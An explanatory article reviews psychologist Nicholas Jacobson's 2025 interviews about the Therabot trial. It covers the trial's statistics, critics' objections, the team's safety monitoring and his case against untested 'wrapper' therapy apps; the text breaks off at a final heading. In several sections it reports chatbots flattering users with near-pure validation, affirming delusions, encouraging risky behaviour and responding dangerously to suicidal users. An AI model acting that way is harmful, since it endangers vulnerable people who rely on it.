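# Nicholas Jacobson's 2025 media interviews on Therabot and AI therapy

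## What did the Therabot trial find, and where did Jacobson talk about it?

Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, is the senior author of the first randomized trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. Generative AI composes new text in reply to a user instead of choosing from a fixed set of approved answers. The trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Jacobson's lab, on people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. *NEJM AI*, a sister journal of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published the results on 27 March 2025. Over the rest of that year, Jacobson explained them to newspapers, broadcasters, news agencies and podcasts. He also warned about the therapy apps already on sale, most of which had no comparable evidence behind them.

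Jacobson is an associate professor of biomedical data science and psychiatry at Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine. His collaborator Michael Heinz, the paper's first author, is an assistant professor there and a practicing psychiatrist at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center. The two began work on Therabot in 2019, according to Valley News (2026), well before ChatGPT was released. Users type into a smartphone app, either to answer a prompt about how they feel or whenever they want to talk. Psychiatric News reported in *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* that the team trained Therabot on therapist–patient dialogues its own experts had written to simulate cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured talking treatment for changing unhelpful habits of thought and behavior.

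### How the trial worked

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues reported the trial in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to a summary by Jacobson's research center at Dartmouth, the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. They randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they kept access for another four weeks without prompts. Both groups filled in symptom questionnaires at the start, at week four and at week eight. The trial ran from 11 March to 30 August 2024, according to the US National Library of Medicine's registry entry, *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*.

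The average participant was about 34 years old, and roughly 60% were women. Almost three quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no medication or other therapy at the time, according to Dartmouth's press release, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Participants qualified by reporting clinically significant symptoms themselves, as Psychiatric News noted, so the release's description of them as "diagnosed with" the three conditions is too strong. The third group had no established eating disorder, only an elevated risk of one. A later review, *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, therefore treats that part of the trial as evidence about prevention.

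The trial used a waitlist control, a comparison group that gets the treatment only after the trial has ended, because people with depression often improve without treatment. Many sign up for a study when they feel at their worst, and some recover or return toward their usual state in the following weeks. The waitlist group answers the same questions over the same eight weeks, so researchers can subtract its improvement from that of the treated group. The difference is the effect of having Therabot rather than nothing from the study, which includes the effects of attention, novelty and the expectation of getting help as well as the therapy itself.

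A waitlist can also distort the comparison. Paul Appelbaum, a Columbia University psychiatrist who had no part in the trial, wondered whether the discouragement of being told to wait caused part of the gap between the groups. If so, the waitlist group did worse than untreated people normally would, and Therabot looks better than it should. His comments appeared in a Medscape Medical News article that Awesome Capital reposted as *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025).

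### What changed in each group

The Medscape article gave the average change on each questionnaire. A minus sign means fewer symptoms. The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if Therabot had no effect.

| Condition and questionnaire | Week | Therabot | Waitlist | Gap | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (Patient Health Questionnaire-9) | 4 | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 | <0.001 |
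| | 8 | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 | <0.001 |
| Anxiety (Generalized Anxiety Disorder Questionnaire) | 4 | −2.32 | −0.13 | 2.19 | 0.001 |
| | 8 | −3.18 | −1.11 | 2.07 | 0.003 |
| Eating disorder risk (Weight Concerns Scale) | 4 | −9.83 | −1.66 | 8.17 | 0.008 |
| | 8 | −10.23 | −3.70 | 6.53 | 0.03 |

Therabot did better in all six comparisons. The gap stayed about the same for depression and anxiety through the second month, after the daily prompts had stopped. It narrowed for weight concerns, and the eight-week result for weight concerns is statistically the weakest of the six.

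The three questionnaires use different scales, so a gap of 8 points on one is not necessarily bigger than a gap of 3 on another. To compare them, researchers use an effect size, which is the difference in change between two groups divided by the spread of scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Heinz and colleagues reported effect sizes of 0.845 to 0.903 for depression, 0.794 to 0.840 for anxiety and 0.627 to 0.819 for weight concerns. In the depression group, a gap of about 3.6 points equaled nearly one unit of spread, so one unit was roughly 4 points.

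These are high figures for the field. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.30. Its search for studies closed on 5 March 2025, three weeks before the Therabot paper came out. The comparison is loose, though, because the pool included a trial of a chatbot in an English-speaking course and another in which ChatGPT helped explain knee surgery to patients, neither of which resembles four weeks of therapy for clinical depression. Results also varied so much between trials that the expected range for a new one was −0.85 to 1.67, and Therabot's results fall well within it.

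### The 51% figure

Dartmouth announced that symptoms in the Therabot trial fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. The depression figure was the most widely repeated. It appeared in the New York Times article that The Star reprinted as *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), and the podcast host John Moe opened Maximum Fun's *Depresh Mode Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025) with it.

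The 51% drop describes the Therabot group alone, from the start of the trial to week eight. The group's average depression score fell by 7.93 points on a scale from 0 to 27. If that is a 51% drop, the average score started at about 15.5, which doctors conventionally class as moderately severe depression, and ended at about 7.6, in the mild range.

The waitlist group had no chatbot, and its average score fell by 4.22 points. Assuming it started at about the same score as the Therabot group, as random assignment makes likely, it fell 27% to about 11.3, which is moderate depression. That was slightly more than half the Therabot group's improvement. Therabot added the remaining 3.71 points of that improvement, or about 24% of the starting score.

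This difference is still worthwhile, since on average it separates mild from moderate symptoms. But it is less than half of what a reader would infer from "a 51% reduction." Readers can't tell this from the percentage, which is calculated without the waitlist group.

Subtracting the waitlist group's improvement reduces the other two results by a smaller proportion. Anxiety fell by 31% with Therabot and about 11% on the waitlist, while weight concerns fell by 19% with Therabot and about 7% on the waitlist. Roughly two thirds of each improvement with Therabot was therefore beyond what happened on the waitlist. The most quoted of the three percentages overstates Therabot's contribution the most.

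### How much people used it, and how they felt about it

About 95% of the people with access to Therabot used it. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, on average they sent 260 messages, opened it on 24 different days and spent 6.18 hours with it. The center says those hours cover the first four weeks, whereas Dartmouth says they cover the whole trial. Dartmouth's account fits better with the center's own count of days, since the heaviest user was active on 60 days, which is longer than four weeks.

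Use varied widely around these averages, and the lightest user opened the app on only one day. Participants rated Therabot 6.4 out of seven for ease of use, 5.3 for overall satisfaction and 4.9 for similarity to a real therapist. Staff read the conversations during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

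The researchers also measured therapeutic alliance, the trust and shared purpose between patient and therapist, which is one of the better predictors of whether any type of therapy works. Participants answered a standard questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, about things like whether Therabot cared about them and whether they were working with it toward a common goal. The average score was 3.59, with a standard deviation of 1.27, on a form normally scored from 1 to 5. Heinz and colleagues called this comparable to the norm for outpatient psychotherapy. That norm comes from a separate study of other people, since nobody in this trial was assigned a human therapist.

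Jacobson told NPR that the strength of the bond was among the more surprising results. NHPR also ran the story, as *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025). A spread of 1.27 points suggests that a strong bond was far from universal. Some users must have scored well below the average, and the anecdotes about people who nicknamed the chatbot don't include them.

### Where Jacobson talked about it

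Jacobson's first interviews were about the trial and came within days of its publication. Medscape published its article by 2 April. The Dartmouth, the college's student newspaper, followed with a question-and-answer interview, which Ground News (2025) dates to 4 April. NPR and the New York Times reached much larger audiences later that month, and Jacobson spoke at length on two podcasts. One was Depresh Mode, whose episode page, Maximum Fun's *Generative AI Chatbot Delivers Great Results for Mental Health* (2025), is dated 28 April. By early May the focus had begun to shift, and AFP's *US researchers seek to legitimize AI mental health care* (2025) contrasted Therabot with the "unproven and sometimes dubious" apps on the market.

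From late August, reporters mostly asked Jacobson about other people's products. OpenAI's announcement of new mental health safeguards in ChatGPT prompted ABC News' *How AI is replacing mental health guidance* (2025). The hosts of Being Well Podcast's *AI Therapy* (2025) asked him about privacy, bias and "AI psychosis," a loose term for delusions that develop or deepen in conversation with a chatbot. According to press listings at Geisel News, the medical school's news site, the Associated Press sought his view on regulation and used Therabot as an example of careful development. A second New York Times article, which Geisel News lists as *Are A.I. Therapy Chatbots Safe to Use?* (2025), appeared in November. A Stanford press list dates Undark's article on chatbots and mental health to the same week.

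| Date in 2025 | Outlet | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2 April | Medscape Medical News | Article | Trial results, with outside comment |
| 4 April | The Dartmouth | Question-and-answer interview | AI in mental health care, ethics, next steps |
| 7 April | NPR | News story | The trial and the shortage of clinicians |
| 15 April | New York Times | Article | Therabot's failed early versions, the trial and its critics |
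| 24 April | What's Your Problem? | Podcast | How the team built and tested Therabot |
| 28 April | Depresh Mode | Podcast | Whether a bot can provide real therapy |
| 4 May | AFP | News agency story | Therabot against unproven apps |
| 31 August | ABC News | Five-minute video segment | ChatGPT's new safeguards |
| 22 September | Being Well | Podcast | Risks and opportunities of AI therapy |
| Late September | Associated Press | News agency story | Regulation of AI therapy apps |
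| 4 November | Undark | Article | Chatbots and mental health |
| 6 November | New York Times | Article | Safety of AI therapy chatbots |
| 2025, day uncertain | CNET | Two articles | The trial; the risks of using AI as a therapist |

Jacobson describes how participants turned to Therabot when they needed it most in one CNET piece, *Can a Chatbot Be Your Therapist?*, but warns in another, *Using AI as a Therapist?*, that a chatbot's harm can be hard to spot. He also spoke to OUT magazine about how hard it is for LGBTQ+ people to find a culturally competent therapist. Straight Arrow News quoted him in an article on Illinois's restrictions on AI therapy, but the quotation in Geisel News's listing matches the March press release word for word, so it may not come from a new interview.

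## How strong did Jacobson say the evidence was, and does the trial bear him out?

In the weeks after the trial came out, Jacobson's claims varied widely in strength, sometimes within a single interview. He said Therabot's results looked like those of the best psychotherapy trials, and the trial did find large effect sizes. He also said Therabot was probably already as effective as a human therapist. The trial can't show that, because it had no group that saw human therapists.

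### What he claimed

On NPR on 7 April, Jacobson said the effects "strongly mirror what you would see in the best evidence-based trials" of psychotherapy, and likened them to the results of studies that gave patients "a gold standard dose" of the best available treatment. By 2 April he had made a stronger claim to Medscape, calling the effect sizes "huge and clinically meaningful." The Geisel School of Medicine lists the same quotation as coming from an article on digital treatment for schizophrenia, a condition the trial did not cover.

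Those remarks are about the size of a measured difference. On Depresh Mode on 28 April, the host, John Moe, asked Jacobson a different question, whether Therabot was therapy. "I think it is," Jacobson said, and called it "generative psychotherapy." His reasons were that Therabot uses conversation to deliver techniques that have worked in randomized trials, and that its users form a bond with it much like the one patients form with a therapist.

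On the 24 April episode of the podcast What's Your Problem?, he also said he expected Therabot to prove "not inferior" to therapists. The phrase has a technical meaning in non-inferiority trials, where researchers decide in advance how much worse a new treatment could be before the difference matters, then test whether they can rule out a gap that large. His boldest claim, made to Moe, was that Therabot was "probably already" as effective as a human therapist.

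When Moe asked in the same conversation how Therabot compared with a human therapist working by text, Jacobson said the team had no direct evidence on that comparison. He thought many people would not benefit from Therabot and would do better with a human. He said the trial was a decent size for initial work but "not like a convincing trial that I'd want" before a supervised release. In late September he told the Associated Press that larger studies were still needed. So when he said "probably already," he was making an informed guess, and he knew the deciding trial had not been done.

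### Two apparent contradictions

Moe pointed out that this guess seemed to conflict with Jacobson's earlier statement, in Dartmouth's article about the trial, that there was no replacement for in-person care but nowhere near enough providers. Moe asked whether he wasn't now describing a replacement.

Jacobson took the word to mean replacing jobs. He said that unemployment among psychologists stays below 1% even in recessions, and that humans would still provide a large part of care in ten years. He described Therabot as being for people who would otherwise get no care, but added that it was probably already as effective as human care, though not for everyone.

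Both positions can be true. A treatment can match therapists on average even if many patients do better with a therapist and the shortage keeps every therapist busy. But Moe had asked about care, and most of Jacobson's answer was about the labor market. Someone who could choose between Therabot and a therapist would get different messages from the Dartmouth article and the podcast. The trial fits his argument about access much better than his argument that Therabot matches therapists, since most of the Therabot group were getting no other treatment.

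The other contradiction developed over several months. In April, Jacobson wanted a larger, "more definitive" trial before release and said of the technology, "we don't know a whole lot about its safety and effectiveness." In November, the New York Times quoted him as saying, "The evidence for its effectiveness is strong." According to Geisel News, he went on to say that the team was now focused on a careful, safety-conscious approach to making Therabot available.

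Jacobson called the evidence "strong" seven months after he had considered it too thin for release, although no new Therabot trial had reported results in between. The word is defensible for a randomized trial with clear differences on all three conditions, provided it means strong evidence that Therabot beats a waitlist over eight weeks. It is harder to defend given his earlier view of the same evidence. His claims grew stronger again in July 2026, when he was a finalist for a research prize that *Science* helps to award. In an essay for the journal, which the Geisel School of Medicine quotes, he wrote that the intervention could bring "a regime change in the field."

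### Why equal effect sizes don't mean equal treatments

Nick Kabrel, a psychologist at the University of Zurich, used the Therabot trial as the main example in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* (2025) and concluded that it was premature to claim AI therapy was equivalent to human therapy.

An effect size depends on the comparison group as much as on the treated one. In a hypothetical trial, therapists' patients might improve by 10 points on the depression questionnaire, while a comparison group that gets regular supportive phone calls improves by 6.3. The gap would be 3.7 points, the same as Therabot's at week eight. If the spread of scores were also the same, the effect sizes would match, even though the therapists' patients improved by 10 points and Therabot's users by 7.9.

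A large gap is easier to achieve against a waitlist than against supportive phone calls. Many trials of human therapy also use waitlists, and those are fairer comparisons for Therabot. Neither the NPR story nor the Depresh Mode interview identifies the trials Jacobson had in mind.

The effect size also depends on which measure of spread researchers divide by. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal by Robert Meadows, gives the spread of the changes in depression scores as about 6 points in each group. Dividing the gaps by 6 produces an effect size of about 0.6. Heinz and colleagues' figures of 0.85 to 0.90 rest on a spread of roughly 4. Using the smaller spread is not an error, since researchers follow several conventions, but the choice determines whether the effect counts as medium or large. A match with another trial's effect size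 means little unless both trials used the same kind of spread.

The patients may also differ. Kabrel points out that people who answer a social media advertisement are usually motivated and rarely in crisis, while therapists also see people who are in acute danger or unsure whether they want to change. About 60% of the Therabot trial's participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and Meadows thought the paper gave this too little attention. Kabrel's other objection, that chatbot trials mostly enroll people with mild to moderate symptoms, applies less well here. Jacobson told Moe that the average participant with depression was moderately to severely depressed, and the starting scores support this.

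The trial was also shorter than the roughly 16 weeks of in-person therapy with which Jacobson compared Therabot's results. That seems to count in Therabot's favor, but it also means nobody knows whether the gains lasted. Kabrel asks for at least six to twelve months of follow-up, with a record of who relapsed and when.

Participants in the trial knew whether they had the chatbot, and they rated their own symptoms. People who expect a new app to help may report more improvement than they would otherwise. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026), a review of mostly older chatbots, gives this as a reason to distrust the size of reported benefits. Trials of human therapy have the same problem, because they can't hide the treatment from patients either. This makes the results for both Therabot and human therapy less certain,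 though not necessarily by the same amount.

The trial also tested Therabot with staff reading the conversations, and a version with less supervision might do worse.

### What a direct comparison would take

Jacobson told Moe that he compared Therabot with a waitlist first because he wanted a "pure" measure of how well it worked, and an active treatment in the other group would have obscured the size of its effect. That order makes sense, since there is little point in comparing a chatbot with therapists before knowing whether it does anything. "We've done the first thing, but not the last thing," he said. He wanted one of the next steps to be a head-to-head trial that would randomly assign people to Therabot or a human provider.

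A Swedish trial shows how demanding such a comparison is. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (2026), Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring gave adults a nine-week online course in cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). Some got weekly written feedback from a human therapist. Others got feedback that a language model drafted and a psychologist checked, though the psychologist never changed a message. The researchers also misled some participants about who had written the feedback, to separate the effect of its quality from the effect of participants' expectations.

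Symptoms did not differ significantly between the AI and human groups, but the trial did not establish non-inferiority. The researchers had set a margin of 3.32 points on a 68-point scale, and the plausible range for the difference ran from 3.62 points in one direction to 5.91 in the other, so they could not rule out a meaningful difference. They recruited 263 of the 480 participants they had planned for.

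The same trial also shows the risk of comparing effect sizes across studies. Its treatment groups together beat the waitlist by an effect size of 1.23, well above any of Therabot's figures. This doesn't mean a self-help course with weekly notes works better than Therabot, because the patients, questionnaires and lengths of treatment were different.

The margin in the Swedish trial was 0.30 standard deviations. By a standard calculation, a trial with that margin needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of success, even if the two treatments are equally effective. The Therabot trial included only 142 people with depression across both groups, so it would have been too small to settle the question even if it had compared Therabot with therapists instead of a waitlist.

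Neither the larger Therabot trial nor the head-to-head trial had reported results by early December 2026. The Valley News article that VTDigger ran as *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) still relied on the 2025 trial for its clinical results. In the article, Heinz described a different role for the chatbot, helping patients between sessions with exercises their therapist had set. Testing it as an addition to human therapy would require another kind of trial, in which both groups receive human therapy.

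### The bond

Jacobson told Moe that he had expected Therabot to reduce symptoms but was surprised by how long people used it and how attached they became. Participants sent messages just to check in on it, and many nicknamed it Thera. He said their ratings of the bond were "nearly identical to what you'd see with humans."

Moe objected that nobody can bond with a robot. Jacobson answered that people bond with plenty of things that aren't human. He said people had grown attached to earlier digital tools the way they might to a reliable hammer, but that Therabot's users had gone further and trusted it as something they could work with. The bond matters to his case because he thinks it is part of what makes therapy work. A patient who trusts the therapist can agree on a goal and put effort into reaching it.

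Hlynsson and colleagues' trial later gave this some support. People who reported a stronger alliance went on to improve more, while earlier improvement did not predict a stronger alliance. Alliance scores were also much the same whether a person or a model had written the feedback. However, the analysis of timing was exploratory and can't prove that the bond caused the improvement.

There is less support for his distinction between Therabot and the hammer. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review of 20 trials found no advantage in alliance for generative AI over other conversational programs. Simpler chatbots may therefore earn similar alliance ratings.

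Kabrel objects that a high average rating doesn't show whether patients got through tension or disappointment with the therapist and repaired the relationship, which is part of therapy. A good bond doesn't guarantee good technique either. Dolan (2026) reported in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that researchers who scored another chatbot's sessions on a scale for human therapists found it strikingly empathic but inconsistent in applying CBT techniques to the individual.

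Damage's *Mirroring and Pseudo-Empathy* (2025) rejects the bond altogether, calling it "fake empathy" from a device that is always available. Jacobson saw that availability as a strength. He told NPR that people with insomnia had messaged Therabot in the middle of the night and were "getting their needs met in these moments." The trial's eight weeks of questionnaires can't settle whether constant access makes people more capable or more dependent.

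### What critics said, and how far he answered them

One of the earliest published criticisms came from Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network. MindSite News published her letter responding to a story of 1 April under the title *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*. She objected that the people who had built Therabot had also tested it. She added that talking about one's problems usually helps, even with a friend, a pet or a journal, so outperforming a waitlist proves little. She also said that patients want to understand themselves and improve their relationships, as well as have fewer symptoms.

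Her point about bias is fair, but it applies to much of the field. For example, staff of the company Limbic ran the trial reported in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026). Random assignment protects against some of a developer's influence, but not against a favorable choice of comparison group or questionnaire. The remedy is for an independent team to repeat the trial.

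Jacobson largely accepted the point about the waitlist when one of Moe's listeners asked whether the team had tested Therabot against simpler chatbots, such as the 1960s program Eliza. He said they hadn't, and that it would be a good thing to do. Kabrel proposes a similar test, using a control chatbot that makes conversation but leaves out the therapy. If Therabot did better than that chatbot, attention and novelty alone could not explain its advantage.

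Jacobson and his critics disagree less about symptoms than it seems. He told Moe that Therabot deliberately focuses on the problem a user brings, because people won't sit through hours of assessment before getting any help. That is a reasonable design for an app, but it narrows what "as effective as human care" can mean, since the trial tested only the part of therapy that symptom questionnaires measure. Kabrel goes further and would not present chatbots as legitimate psychotherapy until they meet broader criteria.

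The trial also drew qualified support from Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, who told NPR that Therabot was "demonstrating some efficacy and safety" and praised its grounding in psychological science. "Some efficacy" is closer than "huge" to what a first trial can establish. Readers were more skeptical. *Public Responses to the First Randomized Controlled Trial* analyzed about 300 comments on coverage of the trial and counted 213 negative reactions to AI therapy chatbots and 142 positive ones.

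### What later trials found

Other teams' results have mostly been weaker than Therabot's. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta et al., 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a control group. The therapy chatbot's users did slightly better on depression and anxiety, but the differences between groups were not significant. Many participants dropped out, so the trial could have missed a small benefit.

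A trial in *Nature Medicine* came closer to the comparison Jacobson wanted. Limbic designed the trial, in which 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one CBT session by text. Limbic's system outscored licensed therapists at delivering CBT, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026). This is evidence that AI can conduct a good session, but it doesn't show that patients recover as well over a course of treatment, which Jacobson's claim requires.

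Reviews that pool many trials find much smaller benefits than the Therabot team did. In the table, a higher number means a greater benefit over the comparison group.

| Evidence | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot trial, 2025 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| 20 trials of generative AI, reported by Yesil | 0.21 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |

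Even the 0.21 for depression is uncertain, since an effect of zero was still possible under a more cautious calculation. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk.

Therabot could be better than the products in these reviews. Experts wrote its training dialogues, its users had clinically significant symptoms and so more room to improve, and they kept using it for weeks. But first trials often produce larger effects than later ones, and comparing Therabot with a waitlist probably made its effects look larger. The anxiety result stands out most, because neither review found a significant benefit for anxiety, and it is also the result that most needs repeating.

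## What did he say makes an AI therapist safe, and why did he call other apps dangerous?

After his own team had failed twice, Jacobson came to believe that a safe AI therapist has to learn from examples of good therapy, because a language model behaves like the text it learned from. He said people also need to monitor its conversations until there is enough evidence to monitor them less. He called other apps dangerous because, in his account, most of those on sale had neither this training nor this monitoring.

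### The versions that went wrong

Jacobson's team trained the first Therabot on online forums where people discuss their mental health. He told Depresh Mode that this had seemed a sensible start because earlier research linked access to such forums with better mental health among cancer survivors. But when the team typed that they were depressed and asked what to do, the model responded as another depressed person might, with text about having no energy to get out of bed and, in Jacobson's paraphrase, "I just want my life to be over."

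The team then switched to training videos for psychotherapists. This time the model answered "Mm-hm," and within three to five exchanges it usually attributed the user's problems to their relationship with their mother, even though nobody had mentioned her. The team judged about one in ten replies both acceptable and personal to the user.

Jacobson concluded that the models were imitating their training data and that the data were unsuitable for therapy, so the team wrote its own. Experts composed conversations with imagined patients, using techniques that had worked in randomized trials, and a second expert reviewed each conversation before it was added to the training set. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on this, or roughly six months of full-time work each. By mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, the team rated nine in ten of Therabot's replies as personal and evidence-based.

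Those are the team's own ratings, and language models in general were improving over the same years, so the dialogues may not explain the whole rise. The figure also predates the software used in the trial. Jacobson told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, an episode of the CrisisTalk podcast, that the trial used versions of Falcon and Llama 2, two openly available models released in 2023. The team fine-tuned both models, meaning it trained them further to imitate its dialogues.

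Valley News reported after interviewing Heinz that Dartmouth had trained its own model "from scratch." Jacobson's account is more specific and probably more accurate. By his account, Therabot and the apps he criticizes both started with a general model trained on enormous amounts of text, but their developers did different things next.

The team also switches to newer models as they are released. Jacobson said that using the same training data keeps Therabot's behavior similar from one model to the next. That is plausible, but the trial's safety results apply only to the versions it tested, and a new version could make new mistakes.

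### What happens when a user is in danger

Some general chatbots end the conversation when a user mentions suicide, but Jacobson's team decided against this. He reasoned that a person willing to confide in Therabot might refuse all other help, and he did not want to take away the only help they would accept. The experts therefore also wrote crisis conversations for the training set.

Separate models estimate how much danger the user is in. They distinguish a plan to die soon from thoughts of death without intent to act, which are common among psychiatric patients. They also detect self-harm, violence toward others, and dangerous drug use or eating behavior. When a model flags a risk, a red button flashes in the app, and the user can call 911 or the 988 crisis line or text a crisis service. The system also pages the research team, which reads the messages and contacts the user.

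During the trial, staff read every message to and from Therabot in near real time rather than waiting for alarms. Jacobson read almost all of them himself for the first half of the trial and told Moe he "didn't get a whole lot of sleep." Staff followed up on 15 safety concerns and corrected 13 replies, such as when Therabot gave medical advice, which it wasn't meant to do.

Staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages from users, a low rate for a first trial. But if a million people used Therabot for eight weeks and the rates stayed the same, staff would have to correct more than 120,000 replies and follow up on about 140,000 safety concerns.

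Jacobson planned to have staff read fewer messages as evidence of safety grew. In later trials, they would mainly read those that the risk models flagged. He told Hepburn that these models had worked "exceptionally well" at classifying risk, but he did not say how many dangerous messages they missed. His plan depends on that number, because staff who no longer read every message might never see a crisis that the models overlook.

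The 13 corrections concerned what Therabot wrote, but the alarms he described measure the danger a user is in, so bad medical advice to a calm user might not set one off. Heinz gave a reason to monitor the replies too in a November 2025 story that the Geisel School of Medicine quotes. He said generative models are unpredictable and "you can't guarantee in any particular situation how it's going to respond."

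### Attachment and privacy

Jacobson told Hepburn that people could benefit from Therabot only if they formed some attachment to it, and he did not regard that attachment in itself as a safety problem. He wanted to avoid the kind of dependence that people develop on companion apps, so the team borrowed a rule from human therapists. If a user writes "I love you," Therabot asks what makes them feel that way instead of saying it back, which keeps the conversation on the user. Jacobson also thought good therapy was too tiring to be habit-forming, and he said the team saw no sign of problematic use in the trial.

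Heinz was more guarded a year later. He told Valley News that some users were disappointed when the trial ended, and that there was "certainly" a risk of people forming real attachments. The team gives Therabot a cartoonish robot face so that nobody mistakes it for a person, and it builds a formal handoff into the end of each study. Dominic Candido, a psychologist who isn't involved in the project, thought the danger was constant access. He takes emergency calls from his patients but doesn't answer routine questions between sessions, because he thinks that would encourage dependence.

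Jacobson's September 2025 interview on the Being Well Podcast covered privacy, and Heinz has described how the team protects it. Dartmouth runs Therabot on servers it controls, under the standards of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Only approved researchers can see the conversations. The team has never trained Therabot on them, partly because removing names would not be enough to hide who was speaking. A company that rents a model from another firm can't offer the same arrangement so easily, because its users' messages have to pass through the other firm's systems.

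### The case against wrapper apps

Jacobson mainly criticized wrapper apps, which send users' messages to a foundation model (a large general-purpose language model like those behind ChatGPT) with some added instructions. He told Moe that the developer of such an app tells the model to "act as a therapist," builds an interface, and is "off to the races."

He objected that an instruction only steers the model toward something it has already learned, and the internet's material on therapists includes both good clinical writing and fiction in which therapists have affairs with their clients. A developer can improve on this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches attached documents for passages related to the user's message and adds them to the instructions. This gives the model better material but doesn't change how it tends to reply. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights,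 the internal numbers that determine its replies, and Jacobson thought only this would reliably make it behave like a therapist.

One of Moe's listeners asked how a chatbot could challenge users when so many chatbots flatter them. Jacobson agreed that foundation models, and the "skins" that companies put on them, had this fault. He said they offered almost pure validation and kept inviting users to talk about themselves. Therapists have used unconditional acceptance for about 75 years, but he considered it only one component of treatment, and far from the best-supported one. He said that Therabot instead uses Socratic questioning, which leads people to test their own beliefs. If someone is convinced that their colleagues despise them, a validating chatbot might offer sympathy, while a cognitive therapist would ask what the colleagues had actually done.

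A user may not notice the difference, because sympathy is pleasant and the app may look professional. Companies also have a reason to provide sympathy. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, a journal article, argues that companies with commercial general-purpose models have an incentive to increase the time and attention users spend on the product. Therapy should aim for the opposite in the long run, since a patient who recovers needs less of it.

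The publicity around the trial added another hazard, because anyone who heard about the 51% fall in symptoms and searched for Therabot would have found only products that the trial had not tested. Moe searched for it online and found a chatbot that told him, "I genuinely care." Jacobson said it had nothing to do with Dartmouth and that several products used the name. Valley News found two more in 2026, a tool that analyzes chat logs for relationship problems and a subscription wellness app.

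By Jacobson's argument, someone already using a chatbot should ask whether anyone has tested that particular product and whether a person will respond if a conversation turns dangerous. Candido asks his patients to tell him if they use a chatbot because he worries that it and the therapist might otherwise be "working at cross purposes."

### How well the warning holds up

Jacobson told Moe that he expected untested apps were already harming people. He cited his lab's earlier work and reports of people dying by suicide after using chatbots that acted as therapists. He also said foundation models without special training were actively harmful at fairly high rates, but he gave no figure. The deaths were on record, but he was estimating how common such harm was and how much of it came from wrapper apps.

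In an Associated Press story, *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*, Shastri (2025) described lawsuits over users who lost touch with reality or killed themselves after talking to chatbots. These were general chatbots that their makers did not market as therapy. The cases show that the underlying models could fail very badly, and wrapper apps run on the same kind of model. But we can't tell from these cases how often a wrapper app fails, or whether its added instructions make it safer.

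Independent tests in 2025 supported Jacobson's claim that a general model on its own can respond dangerously to someone in distress. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon examined models including GPT-4o and Llama and judged them unsafe as substitutes for therapists. The researcher Tim Hua studied "AI psychosis," which was also a topic on Being Well, and found that some chatbots affirmed false beliefs and encouraged risky behavior.

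The trial evidence is less alarming. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT's users did not do measurably worse than the other groups. But a trial of 185 people can easily miss rare but serious harm, which could still affect thousands of people in a user base as large as ChatGPT's. Deborah Warner, in written testimony to New Hampshire legislators, cited OpenAI data from 2025 indicating that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and that about 1.2 million people had expressed suicidal plans or intent to it. If ChatGPT had handled 99% of those people well, about 12,000 would still have received a bad response.

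Developers have since replaced the models in the 2025 tests, so those results are a poor guide to how chatbots behave in late 2026. Hepburn told Jacobson that she had tried ChatGPT and Claude months apart and found that their safeguards had already changed. Sometimes the phrase "I don't want to be here anymore" triggered them, and sometimes only explicit keywords did. A wrapper app inherits such changes whether or not its developer wants them, so its safety can improve without any work by the developer, or get worse after someone has tested it.

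Better models may also weaken Jacobson's distinction between prompting and training. He told Moe that models had become dramatically better at recognizing sarcasm over five years, and that the whole field had progressed. A newer model might follow an instruction to challenge the user much more faithfully than the ones he had in mind. His team could find out by testing Therabot against a well-prompted foundation model, but they had not done so when he spoke to Moe. His warning about untested products is therefore stronger than his claim that prompting can't produce a safe one.

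### Why he wanted regulation but opposed a bill

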